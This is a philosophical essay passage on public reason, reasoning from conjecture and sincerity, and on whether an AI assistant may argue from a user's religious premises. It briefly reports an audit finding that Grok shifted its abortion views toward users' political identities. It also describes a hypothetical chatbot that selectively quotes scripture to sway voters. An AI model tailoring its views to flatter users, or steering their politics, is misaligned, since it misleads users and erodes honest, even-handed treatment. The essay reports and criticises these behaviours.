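Habermas asks even less of ordinary speakers. In *Religion in the Public Sphere*, he accepts the objection that many believers cannot separate their politics from their faith. He concludes that the state may demand independent, secular justifications only from people who hold or are running for public office. He describes an "institutional threshold" between the informal public sphere, where citizens may argue in religious language, and the parliaments, courts and ministries, where only secular reasons count. He would even have parliamentary rules allow the presiding officer to strike religious justifications from the minutes.

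A religious insight can cross the threshold only if someone translates it into language that everyone can follow. Habermas makes this a task that believers share with other citizens. An assistant could help by restating a user's biblical argument for the safety net in terms that her secular neighbours can weigh. But an assistant that argues from a user's own premises often works in the opposite direction, starting with a policy and looking for support in the user's scripture. Habermas's threshold does not forbid this, but he welcomed religious speech partly because other citizens might learn from it, and they learn little when an assistant tells believers what their faith implies.

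Laborde's view also leaves a private chat unrestricted. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* on her work explains that officials must give accessible reasons for their own actions, but a chatbot's answer to a private question is not an official's action.

Vallier (2015), in *Public justification versus public deliberation*, reaches a similar conclusion from the convergence side. He separates public justification from public deliberation, which is what people say when they argue about a law, though liberals had usually treated the two as one. He holds that the ideal of public justification does not restrain how citizens deliberate, but does restrain those who have a substantial impact on the use of coercive power, by which he means political officials. His Principle of Convergent Restraint requires legislators to advance proposals that each person has sufficient reason to accept. Because the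 principle applies to the proposal, it does not by itself dictate what a legislator says in its defense.

The separation between citizens and officials is less clear in practice, because what voters say to one another affects what officials propose. Usually so many people share that influence that no single speaker has much of it. A company whose assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people may be an exception.

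### The grocery store

In *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty*, Wong defends the consensus view for officials and explains why ordinary conversation is different. He starts with a case much like the safety net example. Ada, a Catholic, and Ben, an atheist Rawlsian, vote for the same welfare policy. Ada does so because of the golden rule in Matthew 7:12. Ben can follow her reasoning, so it is not obvious that either has disrespected the other.

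Wong argues that citizens own political power together, as a corporate body, and that officials hold it in trust for them. He imagines that Ada and Ben, two of the owners of a worker-owned grocery store, take turns buying stock. Ada comes back with several large boxes of ice cream and explains that she loves chocolate ice cream. Ben may not mind, because he likes another flavour of the same brand. Wong thinks she has wronged him anyway, since she spent the store's money as if it were her own. If she had said that local customers like ice cream and the store would profit from selling it, Ben could have disputed her forecast and still seen that she was buying for the store. Like Ada, an official has to act in the owners' common interest and justify her decisions in terms they can all assess.

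Wong therefore distinguishes between respecting someone as an interlocutor and respecting them as a co-owner. I respect you as an interlocutor if I accept that you start from different beliefs and try to follow your reasoning or explain mine. Wong grants that in private one person may reason from another's point of view and tell her which option would be best for her, while admitting that he disagrees with her outlook. To respect you as a co-owner, I must give reasons that we can both judge by common standards. Wong thinks convergence theorists wrongly apply the ethics of conversation to the exercise of public power.

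They could reply that each citizen owns a separate share of power, and that an elected official answers only to the people who voted for her. Wong rejects this for much the same reason as Weithman, which is that citizens should be able to see the law as their joint work. The dispute matters little for an assistant in a private chat, because the assistant holds no public power on either view.

So the interlocutor's standard fits the assistant better than the co-owner's, and Wong's example of stepping into another person's shoes is close to what an assistant does when it argues from a user's premises. The fit is imperfect because Wong's speakers are fellow citizens who explain themselves to each other, while an assistant has no faith of its own to explain and takes part because someone has asked it for a service.

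That makes it more like a hired adviser, such as the fund manager in one of Wong's examples. If a client dislikes the shares her manager picks, he still respects her if he can defend the choice by norms they have in common, such as the norm that he should maximise her profits. The standard here is the client's purposes. Similarly, if a Muslim student asks what her own commitments imply about taking a loan at interest, reasons from Islamic law are the ones she has asked for and can assess. A fund manager also has a duty not to betray his client by steering her money towards his own benefit, and a company would wrong its users in a similar way if it steered their political reasoning towards its own ends.

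### Having a reason and being given one

It is tempting to think that the convergence view settles the matter in the assistant's favour. The argument would run as follows:

1. The Christian's reading of Isaiah can justify the safety net to her.
2. So an assistant may offer her Isaiah as a reason to support the safety net.

The second claim, about how a speaker may behave, does not follow from the first, which is about the relation between a law and a person. A law can satisfy a principle of that kind without any debate, so the principle does not determine who may say what to whom.

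Whether a law is justified to someone is a separate question from whether she was persuaded to support it fairly. Suppose the sponsor of a welfare bill pays for a chatbot that quotes Isaiah to Christians and Nozick to libertarians, and that leaves out anything in either source that would help the bill's opponents. If these people's reasons for the bill are sufficient, it is justified to them, but they have good grounds to complain about how they came to support it. Conversely, a friend may do nothing wrong by taking a Christian through Deuteronomy 15, even if the Christian has other reasons that defeat the case for the law, so that it is not justified to her.

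Gaus described a case close to the assistant's, in a passage Wong quotes. Gaus thought virtue theory, which bases ethics on good character, gave a mistaken account of social morality. He imagined discussing rules of property with a colleague who accepted virtue theory, and pointing out that it favoured one rule over another. He saw no insincerity, manipulation or deception in this, because he believed she had considerable warrant for her view.

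That verdict seems right, but it depends on facts about the conversation. The colleague presumably knows virtue theory at least as well as Gaus does and can tell him if he has misapplied it, and she probably knows that he rejects it. A user who asks a chatbot about her religion may know too little about its teachings to catch a mistake. The convergence view doesn't settle whether the chatbot may argue from her religion in that case. Rawls discussed such arguments, which he called "reasoning from conjecture", and set conditions on them that do not come from his account of legitimate law.

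Convergence theorists hold that religious reasons can help justify a law to some people, so on their view an assistant that offers such reasons for supporting a law is not encouraging a mistake about what can justify coercion. Consensus theorists can also let the assistant offer them, because a private chat belongs to the background culture. The choice between the two views therefore matters less for assistants than one might expect.

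### Public reason in research on AI

Recent research on AI has not filled this gap. Most of the work that draws on public reason uses Rawls's account and asks whose values should shape an AI system. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare leaving that choice to experts with leaving it to the people affected. They find that democratic methods may still fail to prevent illegitimate coercion through AI systems, and they lean towards combining expert judgement with public participation, with safeguards against monopoly. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses public reason to assess "constitutions", the written principles that developers use to train models. It interprets Rawls as requiring that a constitution be acceptable to everyone under its authority, and derives tests of fairness and consensus from this requirement.

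*Justice After Identity* (2026) discusses another of Rawls's ideas, the original position, in which people choose principles of justice impartially because they don't know who they will be in society. The paper suggests that a language model might instead offer a "view from everywhere", because it has learned from the writing of people with many identities. This could help a developer who wants a model to find principles that everyone might accept, but a Catholic who asks for a Catholic argument wants the model to argue from one particular perspective.

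*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, by Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), is closer to the assistant's case because it deals with what models say to users. Rawls held that the state should not favour any comprehensive doctrine, and Fisher and colleagues extend this idea to private AI developers. The extension needs more argument than they give, since the state has to be neutral largely because it can force people to obey, and a developer cannot. They also give reasons for neutrality that do not depend on coercion, such as respect for users' autonomy and the difficulty of knowing which view is best.

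Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality cannot be achieved, so they propose ways to approximate it. One is "reasonable pluralism", which means answering with all the reasonable viewpoints on a question. Another is "uniform neutrality", which means giving nearly the same answer regardless of what the system knows about the user. A third, "reflective neutrality", pairs each user with a model that shares the user's political leaning. They rate uniform neutrality well on fairness and safety but poorly on user agency, and give reflective neutrality the opposite ratings.

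Reflective neutrality matches a user's political leaning instead of reasoning from her premises, so it differs from the convergence view, though the two may look alike. For example, Catholic teaching might lead a conservative Catholic to a view of immigration that her party rejects, but a model chosen to share her leaning might never present that view.

The convergence view seems the most favourable to an assistant that argues in each user's own terms, yet work on language models that uses Gaus's or Vallier's version of it is hard to find.

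### Does a large audience create duties?

Unlike an ordinary citizen, a large AI company cannot claim that it has hardly any effect on the law. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites company figures of more than 900 million monthly users for both OpenAI and Google, many of whom get political information from the companies' AI systems.

Timoneda also tested how such systems treat different users by running 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers. The scripted users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. An older release of Grok, xAI's assistant, shifted towards the views of both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while a newer release did so only for conservatives. Whoever controls a system's political behaviour therefore has a power that a parish priest lacks. Timoneda concludes that they control a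 form of political speech that can change without notice and is subject to no external check on its content.

Rawls knew that some private speakers had huge audiences, but he still exempted television from the requirement to give public reasons. He worried that corporations and other organised interests would distort public discussion through large campaign contributions. To prevent this, he proposed public financing of elections and public occasions for serious debate, but he did not ask corporations to confine themselves to public reasons. Unlike a broadcaster, an assistant answers people in private and adapts to what they have told it, so critics cannot easily hear what it said and reply. This is a good reason to think its developer has special duties, but we cannot infer from it what those duties are.

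A duty to use only shared reasons would do little to stop a company from using its assistant to help one political party. The assistant could defend the party's tax plan to every user by appealing to equality of opportunity and the general welfare, without ever departing from public reason. A large audience is a problem because it lets one company push so many people in the same direction, and the company can do this with shared reasons as easily as with scripture. Even-handed treatment of opposing positions would do more to prevent this, especially if outsiders could check for it.

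Wong gives a better argument for restricting the reasons themselves. Officials tend to be more knowledgeable and persuasive than the people they address, and allowing them more kinds of reasons gives them more ways to mislead. An assistant that can argue fluently from any doctrine may have an even greater advantage. But this is an objection to manipulation, and it would apply equally to an assistant recommending a diet. It does not show that an assistant needs the kind of justification that a lawmaker needs.

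An assistant also has influence but not authority, because voters and legislators still decide what becomes law. Vallier's phrase "substantial impact on the use of coercive power" might cover a company that could swing elections. Even then, his principle would limit which proposals the company could promote but would not require it to defend them with shared reasons.

When officials and candidates use an assistant to draft their arguments, the stricter rules apply to the person who delivers the speech rather than to the assistant. Rawls made candidates and their campaign managers responsible for whatever others say on the candidate's behalf, and the same should hold for a speech written by a chatbot. Suppose a legislator asks for a speech that uses Isaiah to defend the safety net. Rawls would want her to give public reasons in due course, and Habermas would keep the appeal to Isaiah out of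 the parliamentary record. Vallier would ask whether everyone has sufficient reason to accept the bill. An assistant that knows the speech is for parliament could reasonably point out that she will need arguments for citizens who do not accept the Bible.

The case is harder when a system does part of an official's job. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, report that government ministers have promoted using language models to summarise public submissions to consultations. They also describe an experiment that used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train models to predict individuals' political preferences, so that the models could stand in for them in collective decisions. They want to keep language models well away from formal decision-making, but think the models could strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold their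 leaders to account.

A model that condenses thousands of submissions for a ministry operates at Habermas's threshold. Its summary affects which religious objections officials read, and in whose words. The ministry should answer for that summary as it would for a civil servant's, because the model is helping to exercise power that, on Wong's account, citizens own together.

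## What is reasoning from conjecture, and who can do it?

When Gaus told his colleague that virtue theory favoured one rule of property over another, he argued from a premise that she accepted and he did not. Rawls described a special case of this and called it "reasoning from conjecture", because the speaker has to conjecture what the other person believes. He wrote only a few sentences about it, which later political theorists have developed into a method and applied to Islamic law. They disagree about whether anyone is in a position to use it.

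### Four forms of political speech

Rawls contrasted conjecture with public reasoning and with two forms of speech he called declaration and witnessing. In public reasoning, a speaker starts from premises that she accepts and thinks others could reasonably accept, and argues to conclusions that she thinks they could also reasonably accept. She relies on facts that anyone can check. Public reasoning is the only one of the four forms that offers a public justification.

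In a declaration, the speaker sets out her own religion or philosophy and shows how it leads her to support a reasonable political conception of justice. She does not expect her listeners to share her doctrine, and speaks mainly to reassure them. In a dispute over state money for church schools, each side may begin to doubt that the other really accepts the constitution, and Rawls thought both would be wise to explain how their doctrines support its basic values.

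Witnessing expresses dissent. Quakers who accept constitutional democracy and obey its laws may still tell their fellow citizens that their faith forbids war. They disagree with the result of the vote but recognise it as legitimate law. Rawls distinguished witnessing from civil disobedience, which appeals to political principles that citizens share.

In reasoning from conjecture, the speaker argues from what she takes to be the listener's doctrine. She tries to show him that he can endorse a reasonable political conception even if he thinks his doctrine rules it out. If he believes that God wants heresy punished, she might suggest that freedom of conscience is a limit God has set on what people may do to one another. She offers this as a view he could hold consistently with the rest of his faith, without asserting it herself.

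| Form | Premises | Does the speaker assert them? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reasoning | Ones that all citizens could reasonably accept | Yes | To justify laws and institutions |
| Declaration | The speaker's doctrine | Yes | To reassure others that she supports a just constitution |
| Witnessing | The speaker's doctrine | Yes | To dissent from a law she accepts as legitimate |
| Conjecture | The listener's doctrine | No | To show him that he can support a reasonable political conception |

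Rawls required conjecture to be sincere and not manipulative. Speakers must explain their intentions openly, say that they do not assert the premises they argue from, and aim to clear up what they take to be a misunderstanding. He added that the misunderstanding may be partly their own. So an atheist who offers her Muslim neighbour Islamic grounds for free speech should tell him that she is an atheist and wants him to support free speech. She should also be ready to learn that she has misread the Qur'an.

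The goal of conjecture is to win support for a political conception as a whole, with its equal liberties and fair opportunities, rather than for a particular bill. Rawls wanted citizens to hold such a conception on principle. He contrasted this with sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants, who tolerated each other only as a truce. Either side would have imposed its faith if it had gained enough power. A believer persuaded by conjecture would have a religious reason to keep tolerating others even after his church became the majority. He would then argue about particular laws with public reasons, like everyone else.

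Someone who quotes Isaiah to win a Christian's vote for the safety net is therefore not doing what Rawls described. An AI assistant will usually be in the same position, because most people who ask about a tax or a border policy already accept constitutional democracy. Rawls placed no restrictions on such arguments in the background culture, but he valued conjecture because it strengthens public reason, and that reason doesn't apply to every argument from someone else's premises. His conditions on conjecture are easier to extend, because they protect the listener from a false impression of what the speaker believes, and the listener needs that protection whether the subject is the constitution or a corn subsidy.

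### Islamic grounds for citizenship

The political theorist Andrew March has worked out the fullest example of conjecture. In *Islamic Foundations for a Social Contract in non-Muslim Liberal Democracies* (2007), he took up Rawls's invitation to ask whether a particular doctrine could endorse liberal terms of cooperation on principle. He extended the work in the book *Islam and liberal citizenship* (2009).

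March found that the Islamic case raises questions more basic than state neutrality and personal autonomy, where discussions of religion and liberalism often begin. Islamic legal and political traditions had long held that Muslims should avoid submitting to non-Muslim authority and forming bonds of loyalty or solidarity with non-Muslim societies. A Muslim who accepts this has a reason to reject citizenship in France or Canada, whatever he thinks of free speech. March's book takes up four matters in turn: living in a non-Muslim state, loyalty to it, recognition of non-Muslims and their different moral views, and solidarity with them. He first sets out the Islamic objections, then describes what an Islamic doctrine of citizenship would have to contain, and finally looks for Islamic grounds for it.

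In *The limits of conjecture* (2019), Gabriele Badano and Alasia Nuti, who are critics of conjecture, outline March's argument. They explain that some interpretations of the Qur'an make *hijra*, or emigration from non-Muslim countries, compulsory, and deny that a Muslim can recognise a non-Muslim state as legitimate. March draws on existing liberal interpretations of *hijra* and on the concept of *aman*, a contractual obligation to be loyal to a state that gives one protection. A Muslim who lives safely under a non-Muslim government may then owe it loyalty under Islamic law itself. March concludes that the most plausible interpretation of the tradition is consistent with a society in which Muslims and non-Muslims cooperate as equals.

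March is not a Muslim and does not argue that Islam is true, but he does argue that his interpretation of it is the most plausible one. Rawls required less, since his speaker only had to show that the listener *can* endorse a liberal conception. March thinks conjecture persuades people for the right reasons only if the speaker is open with them and sincerely believes her interpretation is plausible. This rules out a speaker who admits to being an outsider but searches the scriptures for any verse that will help her case.

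The Muslim scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im reaches a similar conclusion from within Islam. He holds that Muhammad's earlier teachings, from Mecca, contain the eternal message of Islam, while the later teachings, from Medina, suited a seventh-century society that was not ready for it. He argues that Islamic law, interpreted through the Mecca period, supports the equality of men and women and freedom of religion. Rawls remarked that Muslims would accept this interpretation only if they saw it as correct and superior. A non-Muslim can say that An-Na'im's interpretation exists and fits the texts well, but she cannot sincerely tell a Muslim that it is God's eternal message.

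### Schwartzman's defence

Suppose a believer grants that shared political values favour religious freedom, but asks why they should outweigh a command from God. More public reasons will not answer his question, because he doubts that public reasons take priority. In *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012), Schwartzman proposed conjecture for such cases. Liberals can use it to reason from within the outlooks of at least some "unreasonable" citizens, the Rawlsian term for people who reject fair cooperation between free and equal persons.

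Schwartzman defended the method against three objections. The first is that arguing from premises one rejects is insincere. The second is that an outsider who reinterprets someone else's tradition to suit her own politics is guilty of cultural imperialism. The third is that an outsider lacks the authority to say what the tradition teaches.

The charge of insincerity is the easiest to answer, because Rawls's conditions already require the speaker to disclose that she does not hold the belief she is reasoning from. Once she has said so, she deceives nobody by saying what follows from it. Schwartzman could hardly require less disclosure, given his wider view of sincerity. His law school's profile, *Micah J. Schwartzman*, describes his view that insincere officials both disrespect the people they govern and corrupt public deliberation.

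Stevens and Clayton's *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable* reports two of Schwartzman's replies on authority. The first is that an outsider can present her scholarly credentials, which show that she has taken the trouble to learn. Some believers will say that this is not enough, because nobody can understand their faith without living it, or grasp the Qur'an without reading it in Arabic. Schwartzman's second reply is that they have set the standard unreasonably high, and that a view outsiders cannot learn about is hardly a suitable basis for political power. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to write his religion into law, but it has much less force against a believer who only wants other people to stop explaining his religion to him.

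Stevens and Clayton reject the charge of cultural imperialism because a speaker who reasons from conjecture accepts the tradition's basic beliefs for the sake of argument rather than attacking them. This is true of the starting points, but every large religion contains rival interpretations, and an outsider who promotes one of them takes sides in a dispute among believers. Believers may sometimes benefit from this. Stevens and Clayton, citing Schwartzman, accept that an outsider may be the better person to make the argument when a member would risk ostracism or a charge of heresy by making it.

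### Ian, Donald and Richard

In *When God Commands Disobedience* (2014), Matthew Clayton and David Stevens ask who should speak to religious citizens who reject liberal principles. They focus on people who believe that God's commands override the law, in extreme cases even the law against violence. An appeal to shared political values does not address that belief. Clayton and Stevens conclude that liberals must sometimes give a religious answer and argue that these believers have misunderstood their faith. They admit that this makes political liberalism partly a comprehensive doctrine rather than a purely political one.

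They illustrate the difficulty with three citizens, whose case Wong (2018), in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, retells. Ian wants the state to enforce his religion because he believes that God commands it. Donald also believes in divine commands, but thinks they include a command to leave people free in matters of faith. Richard does not believe in divine commands at all and supports liberal democracy because of his own reflection on political morality. Donald and Richard are both reasonable citizens, and a liberal politician who wants to change Ian's mind has three things she could say:

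- She could tell Ian that there are no divine commands, but this alienates Donald.
- She could tell Ian that God commands religious freedom, but this alienates Richard.
- She could tell Ian that *if* he believes in divine commands, he should accept religious freedom. This contradicts neither Donald nor Richard, but it looks disingenuous, because she wants a liberal conclusion and will read Ian's scriptures in whatever way produces one.

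To avoid the dilemma, Clayton and Stevens propose a division of labour in which politicians and political philosophers leave religious argument to reasonable citizens who share the faith of the people they hope to persuade. In the example, Donald should talk to Ian. Donald can sincerely say that God commands religious freedom, and because he does not speak for the state, Richard has no reason to feel that the state has adopted Donald's religion.

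Wong, who also devised the grocery store example, thinks the politician can safely make the conditional argument. The politician neither affirms nor denies that there are divine commands, so she alienates nobody. Like nearly everyone, she enters the discussion with a view of her own, and this isn't disingenuous unless she hides it, for example by posing as a Christian with no interest in liberalism. Wong also asks her to be open-minded enough to correct her reading of Ian's scriptures, and even to give up her liberalism if he offers strong enough reasons against it.

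### A senator at Liberty University

Wong gives Bernie Sanders as an example of a politician who did this. In September 2015, while running for president, Sanders spoke to about 12,000 people at Liberty University, a leading evangelical institution. Sanders, a secular Jew, told the audience he was neither a theologian nor an expert on the Bible. He quoted the golden rule from Matthew 7:12 and the call for justice to roll on like a river in Amos 5:24, and cited Pope Francis on financial reform. He used these sources to argue that Christians should find the scale of income inequality in America intolerable.

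Wong concedes that one short speech was unlikely to move most of the conservative students. But he reports that a number of them appreciated Sanders's sincerity and some became supporters. He quotes one who liked what Sanders said about childhood poverty and hunger. This evidence, taken from newspaper stories, shows that an outsider can argue from scripture without causing widespread offence, but a few students' comments cannot show how often such arguments persuade.

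The speech also fits Rawls's definition poorly. Sanders wanted Christians who already lived and voted under a democratic constitution to share his view of inequality. He was not trying to convince people who rejected constitutional democracy that their faith allowed them to accept it. The speech is therefore a better precedent for an AI assistant that discusses the safety net than for conjecture as Rawls meant it. Sanders still met the conditions of openness, and this seems to have earned him much of the goodwill he received.

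In their rejoinder to Wong, Clayton and Stevens accept that an outsider can be perfectly sincere, but reply that she may still seem disingenuous and that listeners respond to how she seems. Some Christian apologists will debate God's existence with unbelievers but refuse to discuss scripture with them, because they think an unbeliever cannot read it without bias. Sanders had the advantage that Judaism and Christianity are closely connected (Amos, which he quoted, is scripture in both), and Clayton and Stevens expect that a Muslim or an atheist would have met more suspicion. A politician who explains the true meaning of Islam to people who have practised it all their lives may also strike them as arrogant.

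Candour can even make matters worse. A speaker might tell a believer that she thinks his religious belief is false, that there is good evidence against it, and that it would support free speech if it were true. She would pass Wong's test of honesty, but the believer may feel that she is humouring him.

Clayton and Stevens think that authority is a further obstacle. Catholics defer to the Pope on some questions, which gives them a reason to believe his teaching on those questions regardless of the arguments for it. An outsider cannot give them that kind of reason, even with a better argument. The history of Catholic teaching on religious freedom supports this. The Church resisted liberal ideas of freedom for much of the modern period, and according to Rawls it committed itself to religious freedom only at the Second Vatican Council, in a 1965 declaration. After that, a Catholic who defended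 religious freedom could appeal to the Church's authority.

Stevens and Clayton say that their objection is pragmatic rather than one of principle, and that it is an empirical question which kind of speaker will persuade more people. Their prediction that insiders will do better is plausible, but they cite no study that compares the two. They also admit that members of one denomination often denounce each other as heretics, and that small differences can be harder to bridge than large ones.

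Bardon, Bonotti and Zech (2024), in *Educating citizens to public reason*, would replace conjecture with interfaith dialogue because they think conjecture faces serious moral and practical objections and dialogue avoids the main ones. They also argue that dialogue supports public reason, partly because both rely on equality, sincerity and self-criticism. In Rawls's terms, such dialogue seems closer to mutual declaration than to conjecture, since people who meet as members of different faiths can each speak for their own.

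### Too few experts and too many steps

Badano and Nuti doubt that insiders would do much better than outsiders. They test conjecture on European efforts to keep young Muslims from being drawn into Islamist extremism, where one might expect it to be useful. They assess it only as a means of persuasion.

Badano and Nuti argue that hardly anyone knows enough to reason from conjecture. Someone who wants to reason persuasively from Islam needs to know the Qur'an, the history of its interpretation and the sources of Islamic law. This rules out politicians and most ordinary citizens, including most Muslims, who typically leave such questions to religious authorities. Scholars such as March and An-Na'im have the learning, but they do not know the person they are trying to persuade. One young man may reject democracy because of how he understands jihad, while another may have no view about jihad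 but believe that religious duties always come before political ones. An argument that helps one may be irrelevant to the other. Badano and Nuti conclude that only local imams are likely to know both the doctrine and the person.

They add that even an imam has to contend with Rawls's burdens of judgment, which keep intelligent and well-meaning people disagreeing. An argument from conjecture first has to change how the listener understands his religion, and then draw a political conclusion from the new understanding. If he already saw his religion as consistent with democracy, there would be no need for conjecture. A listener to March's argument might have to agree that *aman* applies to modern states, that it outweighs the texts on emigration, that it requires loyalty and not just obedience, and that loyalty includes treating non-Muslims as equals. If each step independently had a 70 per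 cent chance of convincing him, the chance of all four succeeding would be only about 24 per cent.

The numbers are only an illustration. Badano and Nuti's argument relies on the number of steps, and they expressly avoid claiming that religious questions are harder than political ones. The argument is weaker when a step is already familiar to the listener, or when several independent arguments lead to the same conclusion, since he can reject one and accept another.

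Their last objection, based on a large body of sociological research, is that doctrine is not among the main causes of radicalisation, though people often express their grievances in religious language. Researchers give more weight to unemployment, discrimination, humiliation, isolation and the pull of existing radical networks. On this account, an argument about the meaning of *hijra* addresses a belief that did not cause the problem.

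Badano and Nuti point out that successful programmes spend little time on theology. The Danish city of Aarhus gives participants a mentor and help with education, work and housing. Mechelen, in Belgium, invested in after-school activities and volunteering, and recorded no residents leaving to fight abroad, although Belgium had one of Europe's highest numbers of foreign fighters. In Birmingham, the military historian Jahan Mahmood gives talks about Muslims who fought in the British army. Engage, a group in Dewsbury, Yorkshire, does present liberal interpretations of Islam, but it also offers football tournaments and help with CVs.

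These examples show that a city can do good work without doctrinal argument, but they leave open whether such argument would add anything, because none of the programmes ran an experiment comparing participants who heard it with participants who did not. Radicalisation is also an extreme case. If a Catholic opposes a law on assisted dying and cites her Church's teaching about human life, her opposition probably does rest on that teaching rather than on a social cause such as unemployment.

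The criticism still applies to many ordinary believers, who hold nothing like a complete and consistent doctrine. In *Fractured Pluralism*, Cíbik and Hardoš (2025) similarly complain that Rawlsian liberalism in general, by emphasizing "doctrines", gives an overly intellectual picture of how people differ. If they are right, a speaker who deduces someone's politics from the official teaching of her church may attribute to her views she does not hold.

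### What an AI system would change

An AI assistant would help most by relieving the shortage of experts. It can discuss Aquinas, the Talmud and the schools of Islamic law with anyone who asks, at almost no cost to them. If it states the doctrines correctly, which needs to be tested, people can hear a competent argument from their own tradition even when politicians lack the time to make one and ordinary citizens lack the learning.

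An AI assistant can also gain some of the personal knowledge that scholars lack by asking the user. A user who says that he could accept democracy if not for one verse has told the assistant where to start. But the assistant knows only what he chooses to type. An imam may have known the same young man since childhood and noticed that he began quoting the verse soon after he lost his job.

The problem of alienation takes a different form for an AI assistant, because its chat with Ian is private, whereas Sanders spoke in public, where Richard could hear him. But the same assistant talks to all three men, and it would contradict itself if it told Ian that God commands religious freedom and told Richard that there are no divine commands. Clayton and Stevens's solution is not available to a general-purpose assistant, which belongs to no faith and so cannot speak as Donald does. A church could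 offer its own assistant and stand behind the answers, but they would then be the church's declarations rather than conjecture. A general-purpose assistant can avoid contradicting itself by telling Ian, Donald and Richard only what follows *if* there are divine commands.

Conditional arguments may also sound less insincere coming from a machine. Few people expect a chatbot to be a Catholic, so it can easily say that it is not arguing as one, and a user who asked for a Catholic argument has no reason to find it presumptuous. Users are more likely to suspect the company that built it. A Muslim in Jakarta may wonder why an American firm's product keeps presenting the liberal interpretation of Islam as the most plausible one. Cultural imperialism is a greater worry here than it was for March, who published his reasoning in a book that other scholars could review.

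An assistant can only partly meet Wong's condition of open-mindedness. It can correct itself when a user points out that it has misread a passage. But its developer shaped its general political commitments in training, and Ian cannot permanently talk it out of them, as he might conceivably talk a senator out of hers. If the developer has trained it to favour liberal democracy, the assistant would be more honest to say so than to present itself as undecided.

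An AI assistant still has no religious authority of its own, but it can report what the Pope or a council of jurists has taught, and a Catholic or a Muslim may accept the teaching because of who gave it. Such a report is often more useful to a believer than a new interpretation, and it only has to be accurate. When the authorities are silent or disagree, the assistant has no standing to settle the question, however much it has read.

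A chatbot would do little about the social causes of extremism. It can explain *aman* patiently at any hour, but it cannot give anyone a job, and a lonely person who talks to it all night is still alone. However much it knows, the argument from *aman* to equal citizenship still has as many steps that a listener could reject. These limits matter less when nobody is trying to persuade the listener. A Muslim student who asks what scholars have said about loyalty to a non-Muslim state gets what she asked for if the assistant sets out their arguments fairly, even if she finds the liberal ones unconvincing.

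## When is arguing from premises one does not accept manipulative?

Someone who asks an AI assistant what her religion teaches about a law, and gets a fair answer, has no grounds for complaint. She might object if the assistant's operator wanted her to support the law and used her faith, which the operator does not share, to persuade her. Jonathan Quong thinks there is something insincere about relying on other people's reasons in this way, and he argues against the whole convergence view on that basis.

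### Quong's argument from sincerity

Quong holds that a citizen who backs a law must sincerely believe that it can be justified to others, not merely seek their assent. Under his principle of justificatory sincerity, which Tyndal quotes, Alf may endorse a law only if he reasonably believes that he and Betty are each justified in endorsing it. In political debate, he may offer Betty only arguments that he reasonably believes she would be justified in accepting. Quong thinks the principle separates public reasoning from rhetoric and manipulation and helps sustain friendship between free and equal citizens.

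Now suppose that Alf and Betty both support a law L. Alf's only reason is Rₐ, which comes from his comprehensive doctrine, and Betty's only reason is R_b, which comes from hers. As Billingham reports it, Quong's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Alf rejects Betty's doctrine, so he thinks R_b is false.
2. A false consideration is not a reason for anyone, so Alf must think that R_b gives Betty no reason to support L.
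3. Betty has no other reason to support L.
4. So Alf must think that Betty is not justified in endorsing L.
5. So Alf cannot sincerely endorse L as a law that is justified to her.

Betty can say the same about Rₐ. If the argument works, no law that rests only on Alf's and Betty's separate doctrines can have their sincere support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on public justification, Quong's constraints also appear to rule out reasoning from conjecture, which Rawls allowed when the speaker was open about it.

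The disputed step is the claim that a false consideration is not a reason for anyone. Quong defends it by saying that justification needs "sound premises" as well as good inferences. He accepts that Betty may be justified in a weaker sense, since R_b may follow from everything else she believes. But he thinks Alf must believe she is actually justified in order to be sincere.

Quong also objects that the weaker sense commits citizens to moderate relativism, the view that conflicting systems of belief can each be justified for the people who hold them. Many reasonable people reject relativism. Wong sides with Quong on shared reasons, but in *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* he rejects this objection. Alf can believe that his religion is true for everyone, and that anyone thinking clearly could see this, and still recognise that Betty reasons well given her own beliefs.

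### Billingham's reply and its limit

Billingham replies that Quong confuses the soundness of an argument with the rationality of the person who accepts it. Deborah, who rejects the authority of the Torah, can truthfully say that Charles has a reason not to eat pork, because the conclusion follows from beliefs he holds responsibly. A doctor can also say that a Jehovah's Witness has a reason to refuse a blood transfusion without implying that the doctor shares the faith. Alf can likewise call L justified to Betty if he means that it is openly justified to her, given her own beliefs and values. Billingham thinks this is the sense that matters for respect, since otherwise Alf's beliefs would determine what counts as a reason for Betty.

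Billingham also relaxes Quong's principle. Alf could hardly know whether every fellow citizen is justified in endorsing a law, so Billingham asks only that Alf not believe the law *cannot* be justified to them.

Alf still may not appeal to just any belief Betty holds. If she accepts R_b because of a factual claim he knows is false, he would be insincere to claim that R_b justifies the law to her. Billingham says it would be disrespectful to justify coercing a present-day Aristotle by appeal to his belief that the sun goes round the earth. The same holds if Alf can see an obvious flaw in Betty's reasoning. If he cannot follow her reasoning at all, he may not simply take her word for it.

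Deborah may argue from the Torah but Alf may not argue from the old astronomy, even though she thinks the Torah's claim to authority is false and he thinks the same of the astronomy. This is because easily found evidence would overturn the astronomy by any standards its holder is likely to have, but no such evidence would make Charles give up the Torah. Billingham thinks that even a belief based on mystical perception of God's commands can be intelligible to an unbeliever, if it belongs to a reasonably coherent worldview.

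Political arguments from religion often combine religious premises with factual ones. A Christian might support a bill on moneylending because the Bible condemns usury and because she has read that the bill caps interest at 10 per cent. If the cap is actually 40 per cent, an assistant may still reason from her scripture, but it has to correct the figure, even if the wrong figure would help the argument she asked for.

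Tyndal describes a speaker, Ari, who ignores this limit. Ari wants Sky to support a policy and tells her that her own beliefs commit her to it, though he knows that those beliefs are poorly formed and the inferences are invalid. Tyndal considers this real manipulation, because Ari sees Sky only as someone to persuade by any means necessary. He points out that the fault isn't specific to religion or philosophy, since Ari could do the same thing with crime statistics. Tyndal concludes that the objection to manipulation is no ground for banning religious and other unshared reasons.

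### Gaus and the virtue theorist

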